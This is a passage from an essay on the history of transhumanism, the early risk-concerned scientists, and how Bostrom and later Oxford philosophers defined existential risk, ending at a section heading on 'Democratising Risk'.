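# Transhumanism and the founding of existential-risk institutes in Britain and the United States

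## Transhumanists, and scientists who warned of extinction, before 2005

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to exceed the biological limits of human lifespan, intellect and emotion. A movement under that name formed in the late 1980s and the 1990s, mainly in California and northern Europe, and its members met mostly on email lists. From 2000, some of them helped found research institutes on existential risk, the risk that humanity becomes extinct or permanently and drastically loses its potential. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence began work in the United States in 2000, and the Future of Humanity Institute began work at the University of Oxford in 2005. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge followed in 2012, and several American non-profits appeared in the same decade.

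Other founders had no part in transhumanism. Since 1945 physicists, biologists and a few philosophers had been warning that humanity could now destroy itself, and they had started journals and conferences on the danger. The institutes drew on both transhumanists and these scientists and philosophers. Before 2005 the two groups had separate organisations and mostly separate worries, with a few points of contact.

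### What transhumanists wanted

Most transhumanists hoped above all to avoid dying of old age. Those who doubted that medicine would manage this in time took an interest in cryonics, storing a body or head at very low temperature after legal death in the hope that later technology can revive the person. Transhumanists also wanted human enhancement, the use of drugs, genetics or devices to raise capacities above the normal range. The most radical proposal was whole brain emulation, or uploading, in which engineers would copy a brain's structure into software that would run as the same mind. A person changed enough by any of these methods would become a posthuman, a being whose capacities far exceed those of any present human.

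The biologist Julian Huxley used the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay for the idea that the human species can transcend itself. In *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (2002), the fullest account from the period, the sociologist James Hughes gives a different origin for the movement's own vocabulary. He repeats a report that the Iranian-American futurist F. M. Esfandiary first used "transhuman" in 1966, while teaching in New York. Esfandiary later renamed himself FM-2030 and became a friend of the Californian transhumanists. Hughes was an officer of one transhumanist organisation and was writing partly about its rival, so his judgements need more caution than his dates and figures.

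Members disagreed about what "transhumanism" should cover. Max More, a British philosopher who had moved to Los Angeles, wrote in 1990 of "philosophies that seek to guide us towards a posthuman condition", which makes transhumanism a goal. Late in 1998 the economist Robin Hanson proposed defining a transhumanist as anyone who believed that new technologies would probably change the world so much within a century or two that our descendants would in many ways no longer be human. This definition is a forecast, which a person could accept with horror, and Hanson asked why hardly anyone did. He suggested that people who accept the forecast may naturally come to share transhumanist values, or that those who expect a bad future may prefer to think about today and leave the talking to optimists. Or most people may think wishfully, so that those who would hate such a change decide that it will not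 happen. He did not settle on an answer. The people who later ran the risk institutes came close to being the kind of believers Hanson had found to be rare, since they accepted the forecast and thought that the change could go terribly wrong.

### Foresight, the Extropians and the World Transhumanist Association

The oldest of the organisations, the Foresight Institute, dealt with a single technology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) the American engineer K. Eric Drexler described molecule-sized machines, which he called assemblers, that would build products by placing molecules one at a time. He called the field nanotechnology. The institute, an educational non-profit in Palo Alto, began the same year in response to the book, according to its *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000). Drexler had argued that breakthroughs would eventually draw public attention,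 and that humanity's chances would be better if somebody had worked out sound ideas by then. The later institutes made much the same case for studying a technology before it exists.

More's own circle had broader interests and was more vocal. In 1988, when he was still Max O'Connor and a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, he and a fellow student who wrote as T. O. Morrow started a magazine called *Extropy*, a word they meant as the opposite of entropy. An email list followed in 1991 and, by Hughes's dating, the Extropy Institute in 1992. In *The Transhumanist Reader*, More and Vita-More describe the institute as the first explicitly transhumanist organisation, though More was one of its founders. It held its first conference in 1994 in Sunnyvale, California, where the roboticist Hans Moravec gave the keynote, on how robots would supersede humans. It had held another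 four conferences by 2001. More condensed the outlook of the "Extropians" into five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order.

The list mattered more than the conferences, because most Extropians never met one another. Thousands of people subscribed over its first decade. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at the London School of Economics, and Anders Sandberg, who had founded a Swedish transhumanist group called Aleph, both wrote to the list and later worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, were regular contributors. In those years Yudkowsky wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible, but he later changed his mind. Drexler spoke at the 1994 conference, but there is little evidence that he took part in the list's arguments.

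*15 Selected Posts from the Vinge Singularity Discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) collects contributions by eight writers to a September 1998 debate about the Singularity, a predicted period of change too fast to foresee. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had tied it to the arrival of superhuman intelligence in a 1993 essay. Hanson pressed Vinge to be more precise, and wrote that two facts were hard to reconcile with the idea that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking. Growth had accelerated enormously over the previous hundred thousand years with no change in the human brain's clock speed, and a century of ever faster computers had done little for growth rates. Finney, a programmer, answered that there might be a threshold, since computers still supplied a tiny share of the world's total thinking power but would supply nearly all of it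 in a few decades. Hanson replied that even then the economy would double perhaps every two years, which might be too slow for what Vinge had in mind.

Vinge then joined in and reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was plausible within years of further progress and that what came after would be harder to understand than past advances. He thought the most likely outcome was a very abrupt "takeoff", followed in likelihood by no Singularity at all, because programmers would never learn to manage complexity. Hanson gave up, complaining that Vinge's dramatic opinions about timing were not part of Vinge's concept and that Vinge would not defend them. Hanson had already remarked that such discussions break up into a list of possibilities, none of which gets enough criticism for anyone to make progress.

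In this exchange, an unusual group of amateurs and academics checked a prophecy by asking what growth rate it implied. The format had limits because there was no referee and nobody had to finish. Some members wanted more rigour and moved to a smaller list called Polymath. One critic thought that list was inbred. Bostrom (1998), in a post headed *Extropians list to become two lists*, defended it as extremely valuable because its members explored fewer questions in greater depth than anyone had before.

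The best available figures on the list's members come from a poll taken in February and March 2002, which Hughes reports. More than 80 per cent of respondents were male and more than half were under 30. Fifty-six per cent called themselves libertarian or chose "anarchist/self-governance", and another 15 per cent held other political views that mostly amounted to support for a minimal state. On average, respondents expected the next event that would radically reshape humanity's future to come in 2017, though 21 per cent expected equal acceleration everywhere rather than a single event. Members chose whether to answer, so the poll describes active members better than silent subscribers.

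Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) in 1998. Hughes dates Bostrom's first organising to 1997 and the work on the association's founding documents to 1998. The founders wanted an association that had room for people put off by the Extropians' politics and that universities might take seriously. The WTA started an academic journal, later the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, in which Bostrom published his 2002 paper defining existential risk. By early 2002 the association had incorporated in Connecticut, with Bostrom as chair of an elected board, and had 1,500 "basic members" and local groups forming in two dozen cities. After some initial tension, the Extropy Institute became an affiliate. In 2004 Bostrom and Hughes founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a small think tank that became a home for transhumanists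 on the political left.

### Libertarians and social democrats

The two wings disagreed about the state. More and Morrow had committed *Extropy* to libertarian politics from its first issue, and "spontaneous order" meant, in practice, that markets create order and governments get in the way. More's recommended reading list included Friedrich Hayek, David Friedman on anarcho-capitalism, and Julian Simon, an economist who held that human ingenuity would overcome any shortage of resources. Extropians mostly saw equality as a threat to their freedom to transform themselves. Moravec expressed this attitude most coldly when a critic asked about the social effects of robots. He answered that it did not matter what people did, because "they're going to be left behind like the second stage of a rocket".

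The WTA's members gave a different reply in their list of frequently asked questions. They wrote that at first only the rich might be able to buy enhancements, and that inequality might widen. A society that found this unacceptable should tax and redistribute, and could fund genetic enhancement through social security, as it funds other services. This was far from socialism, and the document also relies on the hope that expensive technologies become cheap, but it made room for social democrats in the movement. In 2000 More himself moved in this direction. He replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society", argued that freedom needs the rule of law and civic responsibility, and denied that his philosophy was libertarian. The 2002 poll suggests that most people on his mailing list had not changed their views.

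Hughes saw a direct link between these politics and attitudes toward catastrophe. He writes that Extropians occasionally discussed the possible disasters of new technology, but generally dismissed them as easy to remedy or acceptable given the rewards, and left the rest to the market. The WTA's Declaration, drafted in 1998 and published in 1999, says it would be tragic if technophobia and needless prohibition prevented the benefits of technology, and equally tragic if intelligent life died out through a disaster or war involving advanced technologies. It also calls for systematic research into the long-term consequences. Bostrom was one of the main drafters, and seven years later he was directing an institute with roughly that purpose.

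Apolline Taillandier, a historian of political thought, treats the political differences as part of the content of transhumanist forecasts. Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, studies writing on cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence since the 1960s and finds three pictures of how posthumanity arrives, which she names Promethean, spontaneous and scalar. They involve different ideas of what moves history: the unlimited liberty of the individual, the market's power to order knowledge, and the rational adding-up of individual interests over the long term. The third sounds more like Bostrom than like More. All three, she argues, belong to post-war attempts to remake liberalism. Her essay *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* places the mitigation of existential risk among the transhumanist visions. If she is right, concern about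 catastrophe grew up inside the movement and was not simply a correction from outside.

Elise Bohan's doctoral thesis, *A History of Transhumanism* (2018), which she presents as the first book-length history of the subject, begins with the Scientific Revolution and ends by urging readers to take transhumanist ideas very seriously. She later became a research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute (Griffith Review, *Elise Bohan*), so her history is partly a sympathiser's account.

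### Drexler's replicators and the first guidelines

Hughes's charge that danger bored the Extropians does not fit Drexler, who had written about danger at length before the list existed. The third part of his *Engines of Creation*, "Dangers and Hopes", takes up five of the fifteen chapters. The main hazard comes from the assembler, the machine that makes everything else possible. Because an assembler can build almost anything, it can build another assembler. Drexler imagined one that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours and 36 doublings, there would be about 69 billion of them. He calculated that, given enough raw material, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days.

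A real replicator would run out of material long before that, but it would not need to get that far to do serious harm. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes at length a passage in which Drexler described two ways this could happen. Artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the day could crowd out real plants and fill the biosphere with inedible foliage. Tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Drexler concluded, "We cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers". Readers came to know the scenario as "grey goo".

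Five years later, in the chapter *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* of a popular book on nanotechnology, Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit (1991) argued that people can give only so much concern to long-term problems, so they should not waste it on trivial or illusory ones. The same reasoning later led others to rank risks by how much of the future each threatens.

The Foresight Institute then tried to write rules to address the worry. It held a workshop with a sister organisation, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, in Monterey, California, on 19–21 February 1999. At least a dozen people took part, including Drexler, Christine Peterson, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle and the law professor Glenn Reynolds. Foresight published the resulting guidelines on 14 June 2000. Their central rule was that no artificial replicator may be capable of copying itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment.

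Version 4 of the guidelines, from 2004, explains how a designer could comply. The Foresight Institute would prefer that nobody build self-replicating machines, since a factory can make molecular products without them. Any replicator that is built should depend entirely on something that nature does not supply, such as an exotic energy source or a special component, so that it would stop if it escaped. It should also be unable to evolve. A designer can prevent evolution by storing the machine's instructions in encoded form, so that a single copying error scrambles all of them and the copy cannot function. In a living thing, most copying errors leave an organism that still works and may work better.

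In the same document, the drafters argued against a ban. They reasoned that a perfect ban might remove the danger, but one that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave the technology to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it. They modelled their own guidelines on the American ones for recombinant DNA, which privately funded laboratories had followed voluntarily. Their guidelines had two weaknesses: compliance was voluntary, and in version 4 developers score themselves. Moreover, biologists in the 1970s were regulating experiments they could already do, while most scientists doubted that Drexler's assemblers would ever work.

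Between the workshop and the publication, the question of bans became public. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* magazine that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were so dangerous that humanity should give up certain kinds of research. Joy accepted the transhumanists' forecast but rejected their conclusion. Hanson had looked for someone with that view two years earlier and found no one. The guidelines did not begin as a reply to Joy, because the drafters had met fourteen months before his article.

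Grey goo did not last as a leading concern. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology published a paper on how to manufacture without free-living replicators, which the Foresight Institute announced in *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004). Phoenix's centre pointed out that a machine able to consume the biosphere would have to combine five capabilities, including mobility, in one tiny package, which nobody would do by accident. Drexler wrote in Times Higher Education's *You Have Been "Grey Gooed"* that the scenario was an "obsolete distraction". He still thought advanced nanotechnology raised serious concerns, and he considered powerful non-replicating weapons a far greater danger.

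### The scientists' warnings

The other tradition began with a weapon that already existed, the atomic bomb. Before the first test in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, had asked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and calculated that it would not. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom counts that test as the first human-made existential risk, because there was some doubt at the time about whether the atmosphere would ignite.

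Scientists from the project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in the same year, and in 1947 the magazine introduced its Doomsday Clock, whose hands show how close the editors think the world is to destroying itself. The clock stood at seven minutes to midnight in 1947, two minutes in 1953, after both superpowers had tested thermonuclear weapons, and seventeen minutes in 1991. The editors set it by judgement rather than measurement, but it gave newspapers something to report.

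The best short history of the following decades is *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024). Émile Torres, one of its two writers, is a leading critic of transhumanism. Beard and Torres describe how concern moved from the blast of nuclear weapons to the fallout. Hermann Muller, who had won a Nobel Prize in 1946 for discovering that radiation causes mutations, signed a manifesto in 1955 with Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others. They warned that "a war with H-bombs might possibly put an end to the human race", killing a minority suddenly and the rest by slow disease. Two years later Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, started the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discussed disarmament. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

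Environmental warnings joined the nuclear ones, including Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), on pesticides, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which used computer models. The strongest scientific case for possible extinction came in the early 1980s. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs by throwing up dust that blocked the sun. The astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues then modelled a similar chain of events after a nuclear war. In their model, soot from burning cities rose into the stratosphere and blocked sunlight, so temperatures fell and harvests failed around the world. They called this "nuclear winter". Sagan announced the result in a popular magazine on 30 October 1983, before the technical paper came out in *Science*, because he wanted to reach politicians and the public. Other climate modellers soon argued that the effect would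 be milder.

Sagan also estimated how many future lives extinction would prevent. If humanity lasted another ten million years, with a steady population and lives of about a century, some 500 trillion people would still be born. Sagan thought that any assessment of a nuclear war that could kill everyone should count the loss of those lives. Transhumanists later did similar sums with far larger numbers, but Sagan, an astronomer with no stake in posthumans, had published the basic argument five years before the first issue of *Extropy*.

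The scientists' remedies were also unlike any the Extropians proposed. Einstein wanted a supranational body with sole authority over nuclear weapons, and many others called for much more government control of how industry and the military apply science. Beard and Torres find weaknesses in this tradition too. Each scientist tended to focus on how one cause could lead to one disaster, and scarcely anyone compared the threats or asked what they had in common. Many also opposed civil defence and other measures that might help people survive, fearing that these would make the danger seem tolerable.

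### John Leslie, the doomsday thread and Martin Rees

In *The End of the World: The Science and Ethics of Human Extinction* (1996), the Canadian philosopher John Leslie surveyed the known threats to humanity, from war and disease to physics experiments and intelligent machines, and put the chance of extinction within five centuries at around 30 per cent. He based part of his case on the doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter had devised. Suppose that humanity will die out either early, after 200 billion people have lived, or late, after 200 trillion. A person alive today is roughly the hundred-billionth human born. If that person counts as a random draw from everyone who will ever live, the chance of having that exact place in the birth order is one in 200 billion in the first case and one in 200 trillion in the second, so it is 1,000 times higher if extinction comes early.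 By this argument, someone who had thought early extinction only 1 per cent likely (odds of 1 to 99) should raise that estimate to about 91 per cent (odds of 1,000 to 99).

Many philosophers reject the step about the random draw, but the argument interested some Extropians. In August 1998 it led to an exchange about risk that is hard to reconcile with the view that the list did not care about the subject. One member concluded that if the argument was sound, nothing could be done. Bostrom replied, in a post titled *Doomsday Argument is Overemphasized*, that this was a mistake even on the gloomiest reading. People can work on the actual threats, among which he named "black goo", meteor impacts, high-energy physics experiments, nuclear and germ warfare, and environmental collapse. This work lowers the initial probability used in the calculation, and therefore the final one. In the example above,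 cutting the initial estimate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent lowers the final one from 91 per cent to 50 per cent.

Another member asked whether the transhumanist organisations had any part to play. Bostrom (1998) replied on 28 August that the WTA's work in the near future would be mainly educational, which included developing its members' own thinking, and that he would like risks and strategies for reducing them to have a much more prominent place within transhumanism. His reply is evidence for both sides, since one of the movement's organisers took extinction seriously in 1998 but evidently felt that most of his colleagues did not. It is also not obvious that he got the concern from them. He was writing a doctoral thesis on the kind of probabilistic reasoning used in the doomsday argument, so philosophy had led him to the subject at least as directly as the Extropians had.

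Bostrom first presented the paper to transhumanist audiences, however. When he announced *Existential Risks* to the list on 12 May 2001, Bostrom (2001) wrote that he had already presented it at a Foresight gathering and would do so again at Transvision, a transhumanist conference in Berlin. In the abstract he described the subject as the passage from a human to a "posthuman" society and the ways it could go disastrously wrong. By February 2002 list members were debating how the world might end. Finney thought that if humanity died out within a century, the cause would be an ecological collapse, an epidemic, a biotechnological or nanotechnological disaster, or runaway AI. Brian Atkins, writing from the Singularity Institute, which he had co-founded, recommended Bostrom's paper in a thread headed *Top 10 ways the world will end* as one of the more definitive works on the question.

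Scientists separately arrived at the same list of dangers. Martin Rees, a cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal, published *Our Final Century* in 2003. He covered nuclear war and environmental damage, as his predecessors had, but also engineered pathogens, nanotechnology, AI and accidents in particle physics. He gave civilisation about an even chance of getting through the century. That estimate is not comparable with Leslie's, because people might survive a collapse of civilisation. Beard and Torres think it has little scientific value, though they grant that it drew scholars and the public to the subject. Rees had the standing that the Extropians lacked, and he later co-founded the Cambridge centre.

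Accounts differ on whether to group Drexler with the transhumanists or with the scientists who warned of extinction. Hughes introduces him as a promoter of cryonics who spoke at an Extropian conference, while Beard and Torres count him among the concerned scientists who later joined the new field. By 2008, people from both groups were contributing to the same book. In his foreword to Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Rees praised what biotechnology and nanotechnology could do for the poor, warned of new threats that "could be as grave as the bomb", and noted that the *Bulletin*'s clock had moved closer to midnight again.

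## What "existential risk" was defined to mean

Nick Bostrom, who gave his address as Yale's philosophy department, published *Existential Risks* in 2002 in volume 9 of the World Transhumanist Association's *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. Most of the paper's first readers were probably transhumanists. Bostrom wrote for people who already took molecular nanotechnology and uploading seriously, and he cited the movement's own FAQ to define a key word. His acknowledgements were more mixed. He thanked Robin Hanson, Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute and the nanotechnology writer Robert Freitas for comments, but also John Leslie, whose book on human extinction he cited several times. He also credited discussions with Bill Joy and the moral philosopher Peter Singer.

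### Six boxes and four kinds of disaster

Bostrom begins the paper by classifying risks of every kind according to how many people they threaten (one person, a local group or all of humanity) and how badly they would affect each of them. He calls a risk endurable if its victims could recover or find ways to cope, and terminal if it would kill them or cripple them for good. This gives a grid of six boxes. The endurable risks include a stolen car (personal), a recession in one country (local) and the thinning of the ozone layer (global). A fatal car crash is a personal terminal risk, and a genocide is a local one. He marked the box for global terminal risks with an X and called the risks in it existential risks.

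Bostrom uses "terminal" to cover not only death but also outcomes such as severe brain damage or a lifetime in prison, which take away most of a person's potential "to live the sort of life they aspire to". The formal definition applies the same idea to everyone, calling a risk existential if the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The probability is subjective, so a danger that later turns out to be physically impossible was still a risk for people who could not yet rule it out.

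Bostrom gave several reasons for treating these risks separately. People cannot learn by trial and error if the first disaster leaves no chance to try again. Instincts and institutions that grew up around plagues, wars and earthquakes may not respond to something that has never happened. Safety from such a disaster benefits everyone, including those who do not pay for it, so markets may supply too little of it. The harm also falls on all later generations.

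He then divided existential risks into four classes and took the names partly from T. S. Eliot's lines about the world ending with a whimper instead of a bang.

A bang is a fairly sudden extinction, by accident or on purpose. One of Bostrom's examples is an engineered virus. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive for mice had recently produced a mousepox virus that killed all unvaccinated mice and half of vaccinated ones. A terrorist might one day make a similar virus that kills people. Bostrom ranked eleven kinds of bang roughly by probability, as a basis for discussion. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and nuclear war second. The possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody turns it off came third, ahead of both badly programmed superintelligence and engineered germs. Asteroids and runaway global warming came last.

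In a crunch, people survive but can never become posthuman. For instance, a war might destroy industrial civilisation, and the survivors might be unable to rebuild it because their ancestors had used up the easily reached coal and oil.

A shriek is a posthuman future that contains only a small part of what would have been possible and good. In Bostrom's example, an uploaded mind makes itself more intelligent, then uses that intelligence to improve itself again and again until nobody can compete with it. It could then stop everyone else from uploading, and the world would follow the preferences of one egoist.

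A whimper is a posthuman civilisation that slowly goes wrong. Uploaded minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve very fast. Those that used resources for play, or for other unproductive things we value, would be outcompeted by those that used everything for production, and might die out. Bostrom thought that perhaps only a single authority at the highest level, which he called a singleton, could prevent this, for example by taxing the minds that did nothing but produce. A democratic world government would be one kind of singleton.

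He considered crunches much less likely than bangs. He wrote that it would be misguided to put the overall chance of existential disaster below 25 per cent. He called this a subjective opinion, and the paper gives no calculation for it.

### Maxipok

Bostrom argued that because so much is at stake, people who act out of concern for humanity as a whole should usually make reducing existential risk their priority. He offered a rule of thumb called Maxipok, "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is one without existential disaster.

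The name "maxipok" echoes maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Maximin is little help with existential risk because some chance of disaster remains whatever anyone does. For example, the vacuum of space might have begun to collapse in a distant galaxy a billion years ago, and the collapse might reach us at any moment. Bostrom joked that a follower of maximin should therefore assume the worst and start partying.

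Maxipok ranks policies only by their probability of avoiding existential disaster. Suppose one policy carries a 20 per cent chance of existential disaster and otherwise leads to a splendid future, while another carries a 19 per cent chance and otherwise leads to a merely decent one. Maxipok recommends the second policy. The rule also treats all existential disasters as equally bad, so its recommendations depend heavily on which outcomes count as okay.

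Bostrom presented the rule as a suggestion and accepted that there are other moral aims. But he drew strong practical conclusions from the size of the danger. He contrasted work on the worst risks with "feel-good projects" in philanthropy, and argued that if a state refused to help regulate self-replicating nanotechnology, and persuasion failed, other states could be right to attack it pre-emptively.

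### Extinction and global catastrophe

An existential disaster need not involve extinction, since people survive a crunch. Homo sapiens could also disappear without an existential disaster, if successors who lived at least as well replaced it. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from IEET, the think tank Bostrom and Hughes had founded, imagines a species called Gedanken experimentus that evolves from ours over millions of years and is better than us by any uncontroversial standard. Its arrival would mean the end of Homo sapiens, yet it seems like good news. The essay adds that transhumanists openly promote this kind of extinction.

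One can reach the same conclusion without being a transhumanist. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that human extinction would be an especially great loss because humans are unusually intelligent and sentient. If other beings with those properties replaced us, by ordinary evolution or otherwise, that need not be a catastrophe. She adds the word "premature" because the universe will eventually become unable to support life whatever we do.

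A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity could recover. According to *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), definitions vary but tend to set a threshold in deaths, such as a tenth of the world's population, and most include the Black Death. Bostrom's category of existential risk excludes disasters from which humanity recovers. He called even the world wars and the great plagues "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", and he classed a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years as horrible but endurable for the species. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, disputes this distinction. It uses Hannah Arendt's account of the concentration camps as places where totalitarian movements tried to transform human nature, and argues that this already fits Bostrom's description of a permanent constraint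 on potential. Bostrom would answer that such a regime is terminal for the groups it persecutes but not for humanity as a whole.

Cremer and Kemp write that every existential risk is also a global catastrophic risk. This is not quite true under Bostrom's four classes of existential risk, because a permanent end to technological progress could count as a "crunch", one of the four, without killing or impoverishing anyone.

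Readers often confuse existential catastrophe with extinction. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity has a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century. Cremer and Kemp complain that the media repeatedly report this as a one in six chance of extinction, though Ord's figure also includes permanent collapse and permanent dystopia.

### A peaceful humanity that never becomes posthuman

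Under Bostrom's definition of a "crunch", a long and happy human future can count as an existential disaster, the same category as extinction. A crunch happens when "the potential of humankind to develop into posthumanity is permanently thwarted" and human life continues. This includes a future in which humanity ends war, cures most diseases, looks after its environment and lives for another five million years with technology only a little better than today's, but nobody ever becomes posthuman. Bostrom's general definition does not settle whether that future is an existential disaster, because it refers to humanity's potential without specifying what that potential is for.

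The transhumanist premise is in the words "develop into posthumanity". In a note that cites the *Transhumanist FAQ*, Bostrom describes posthumanity as a society of "technologically highly enhanced beings". If a crunch were defined as humanity never again being able to live well, the five million peaceful years would not count as a crunch.

The word "thwarted" suggests an obstacle, so the definition perhaps does not cover a people who could become posthuman but declined in every generation. Bostrom does not discuss free refusal. His main example of a stagnant society is a world government that uses surveillance or mind control to maintain a religious or ecological doctrine. But he also lists "technological arrest", in which nobody prevents the change to posthumanity but it proves too difficult. It is odd to count this case as a loss of potential, since if the change is too hard for us ever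 to make, we never had the potential to make it.

Bostrom wrote that, given his definition, a failure to develop technological civilisation would be an existential disaster, so without technology our chance of avoiding one is nil. Combined with Maxipok, this means a treaty that ended all dangerous research and guaranteed five million peaceful years, but ruled out posthumanity, would score zero, the same as a nuclear war that killed everyone.

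Transhumanists usually argue only that people should be free to enhance themselves. The 2002 wording also depends on the claim that if nobody does so, humanity will have lost most of what made its future valuable, which a person can reject while still supporting the freedom to enhance.

Bostrom also considered a stronger view without endorsing it. If a desirable future has to include the people alive now, a delay long enough for nearly all of them to die is itself a disaster. On this view, even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years later would be a major existential risk, and the 150,000 deaths each day would be part of a disaster already under way. He said this raised a profound question about value and left it open.

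Crunches played only a small part in the paper, however, and Bostrom advised readers not to let them dominate their thinking. Most of his recommendations, such as mapping asteroids, preparing for epidemics and preventing arms races, would still make sense if he had never mentioned posthumanity.

### Three later definitions

Bostrom revised his definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He now defined an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or the permanent and "drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". This definition does not depend on the transhumanist premise, because readers can decide for themselves what is desirable.

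The rest of the 2013 paper is less open. As Cremer and Kemp point out, Bostrom also sorted existential risks by their relation to "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Humanity might die out before reaching maturity, never reach it, reach it in a hopelessly flawed form, or reach it and then ruin its prospects. Never reaching it includes "plateauing", so the five million peaceful years are still a disaster, but for a different reason. Avoiding disaster now requires continued technological growth but not posthumans, since people with unaltered bodies and ordinary lifespans could in principle have a mature technology. About changing human biology, Bostrom wrote only that permanently ruling it out "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". Cremer and Kemp miss this shift when they call failure to reach technological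 maturity the original definition.

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), the Oxford philosophers Cotton-Barratt and Ord then tried to define existential risk without a fixed picture of success. They tested definitions on stories about a totalitarian world government. In one story, the regime rules for thousands of years with no possibility of escape, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. Under a definition that mentions only extinction, the catastrophe is the eruption, although most of the damage was done when the regime took over. In another story, there is a slight chance of escape. Bostrom's 2013 definition does not make clear whether this takeover counts as an existential catastrophe, because the loss is terrible but would not be permanent if humanity later escaped.

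Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as any event that destroys "a large fraction of expected value". The expected value of the future is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a free future is worth 100 units, a future under the regime is worth nothing, and the chance of escape is 1 per cent. The takeover reduces expected value from 100 to 1, so it is an existential catastrophe. If escape later becomes impossible, the remaining unit is lost, which is a second catastrophe. If people escape, expected value jumps back to 100. They call a jump like this an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale.

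They use "value" to mean whatever we care about, so their definition does not need the transhumanist premise. Whether the peaceful plateau counts as an existential catastrophe depends on the values and probabilities each person assigns to the possible futures. Suppose the plateau is worth 1 unit, and that before humanity settled into it there was a 10 per cent chance of a posthuman future worth 1,000. Expected value was then 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1, or 100.9. Settling permanently on the plateau reduces it to 1, a loss of about 99 per cent. Someone who thinks posthuman lives would be no better than ours would replace the 1,000 with 1 and find no loss. Someone who thinks they would be much worse would see the change to posthumanity as the catastrophe.

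Greaves defends a more exact version of this approach. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E − E(C) > α × [E − E(X)]

Here E is the expected value of the future on present evidence, E(C) is what it would be if C happened, and E(X) is what it would be if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. α is a large fraction, and Greaves thinks 90 per cent or 50 per cent would be reasonable. In effect, a catastrophe is any event at least nearly as bad as immediate extinction. With the numbers above, α at 90 per cent and extinction worth zero, the plateau lowers expected value by 99.9 units against a threshold of about 91, so it qualifies. For the person who wrote 1 in place of 1,000, the plateau does not lower expected value, so it does not qualify. Greaves counts only what C would cause, so if people discovered that the dictatorship over them was secretly permanent, the discovery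 would not be a second catastrophe, even though their hopes would collapse.

The idea of a eucatastrophe also suggests a milder description of the plateau. Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe that Bostrom's definition compares our future with the best we could reach, so it counts failing to gain something wonderful as a catastrophe. They find it more natural to use "catastrophe" for events than for things that never happen. Greaves lists human enhancement and the settlement of space among possible future eucatastrophes, and notes that settling space could count as a eucatastrophe even if failing to settle it doesn't count as a catastrophe. If we treat posthumanity in the same way, a society that never takes up the option has missed an opportunity. If that option were suddenly and permanently closed, it could still be a catastrophe for those who value it highly.

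Ord gives the shortest definition in *The Precipice*, where an existential catastrophe is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", with no mention of posthumans or technological maturity. Greaves argues that "potential" cannot mean the best future still possible, because a dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of overthrow leaves that future possible and so would destroy no potential. She concludes that any workable meaning must account for how likely good futures are, which makes the definition equivalent to one about expected value. Ord's definition therefore needs the transhumanist premise no more than the 2015 definition does.

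Cremer and Kemp reply that the premise returns in the rest of *The Precipice*. In the last chapter, Ord dwells admiringly on expansion into space and on transhumanist possibilities. He also counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, and they say he doesn't explain why someone who cares mainly about virtue, freedom or equality should agree. Their complaint is fair, but it concerns how Ord applies the definition rather than the definition itself.

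### The argument of "Democratising Risk"

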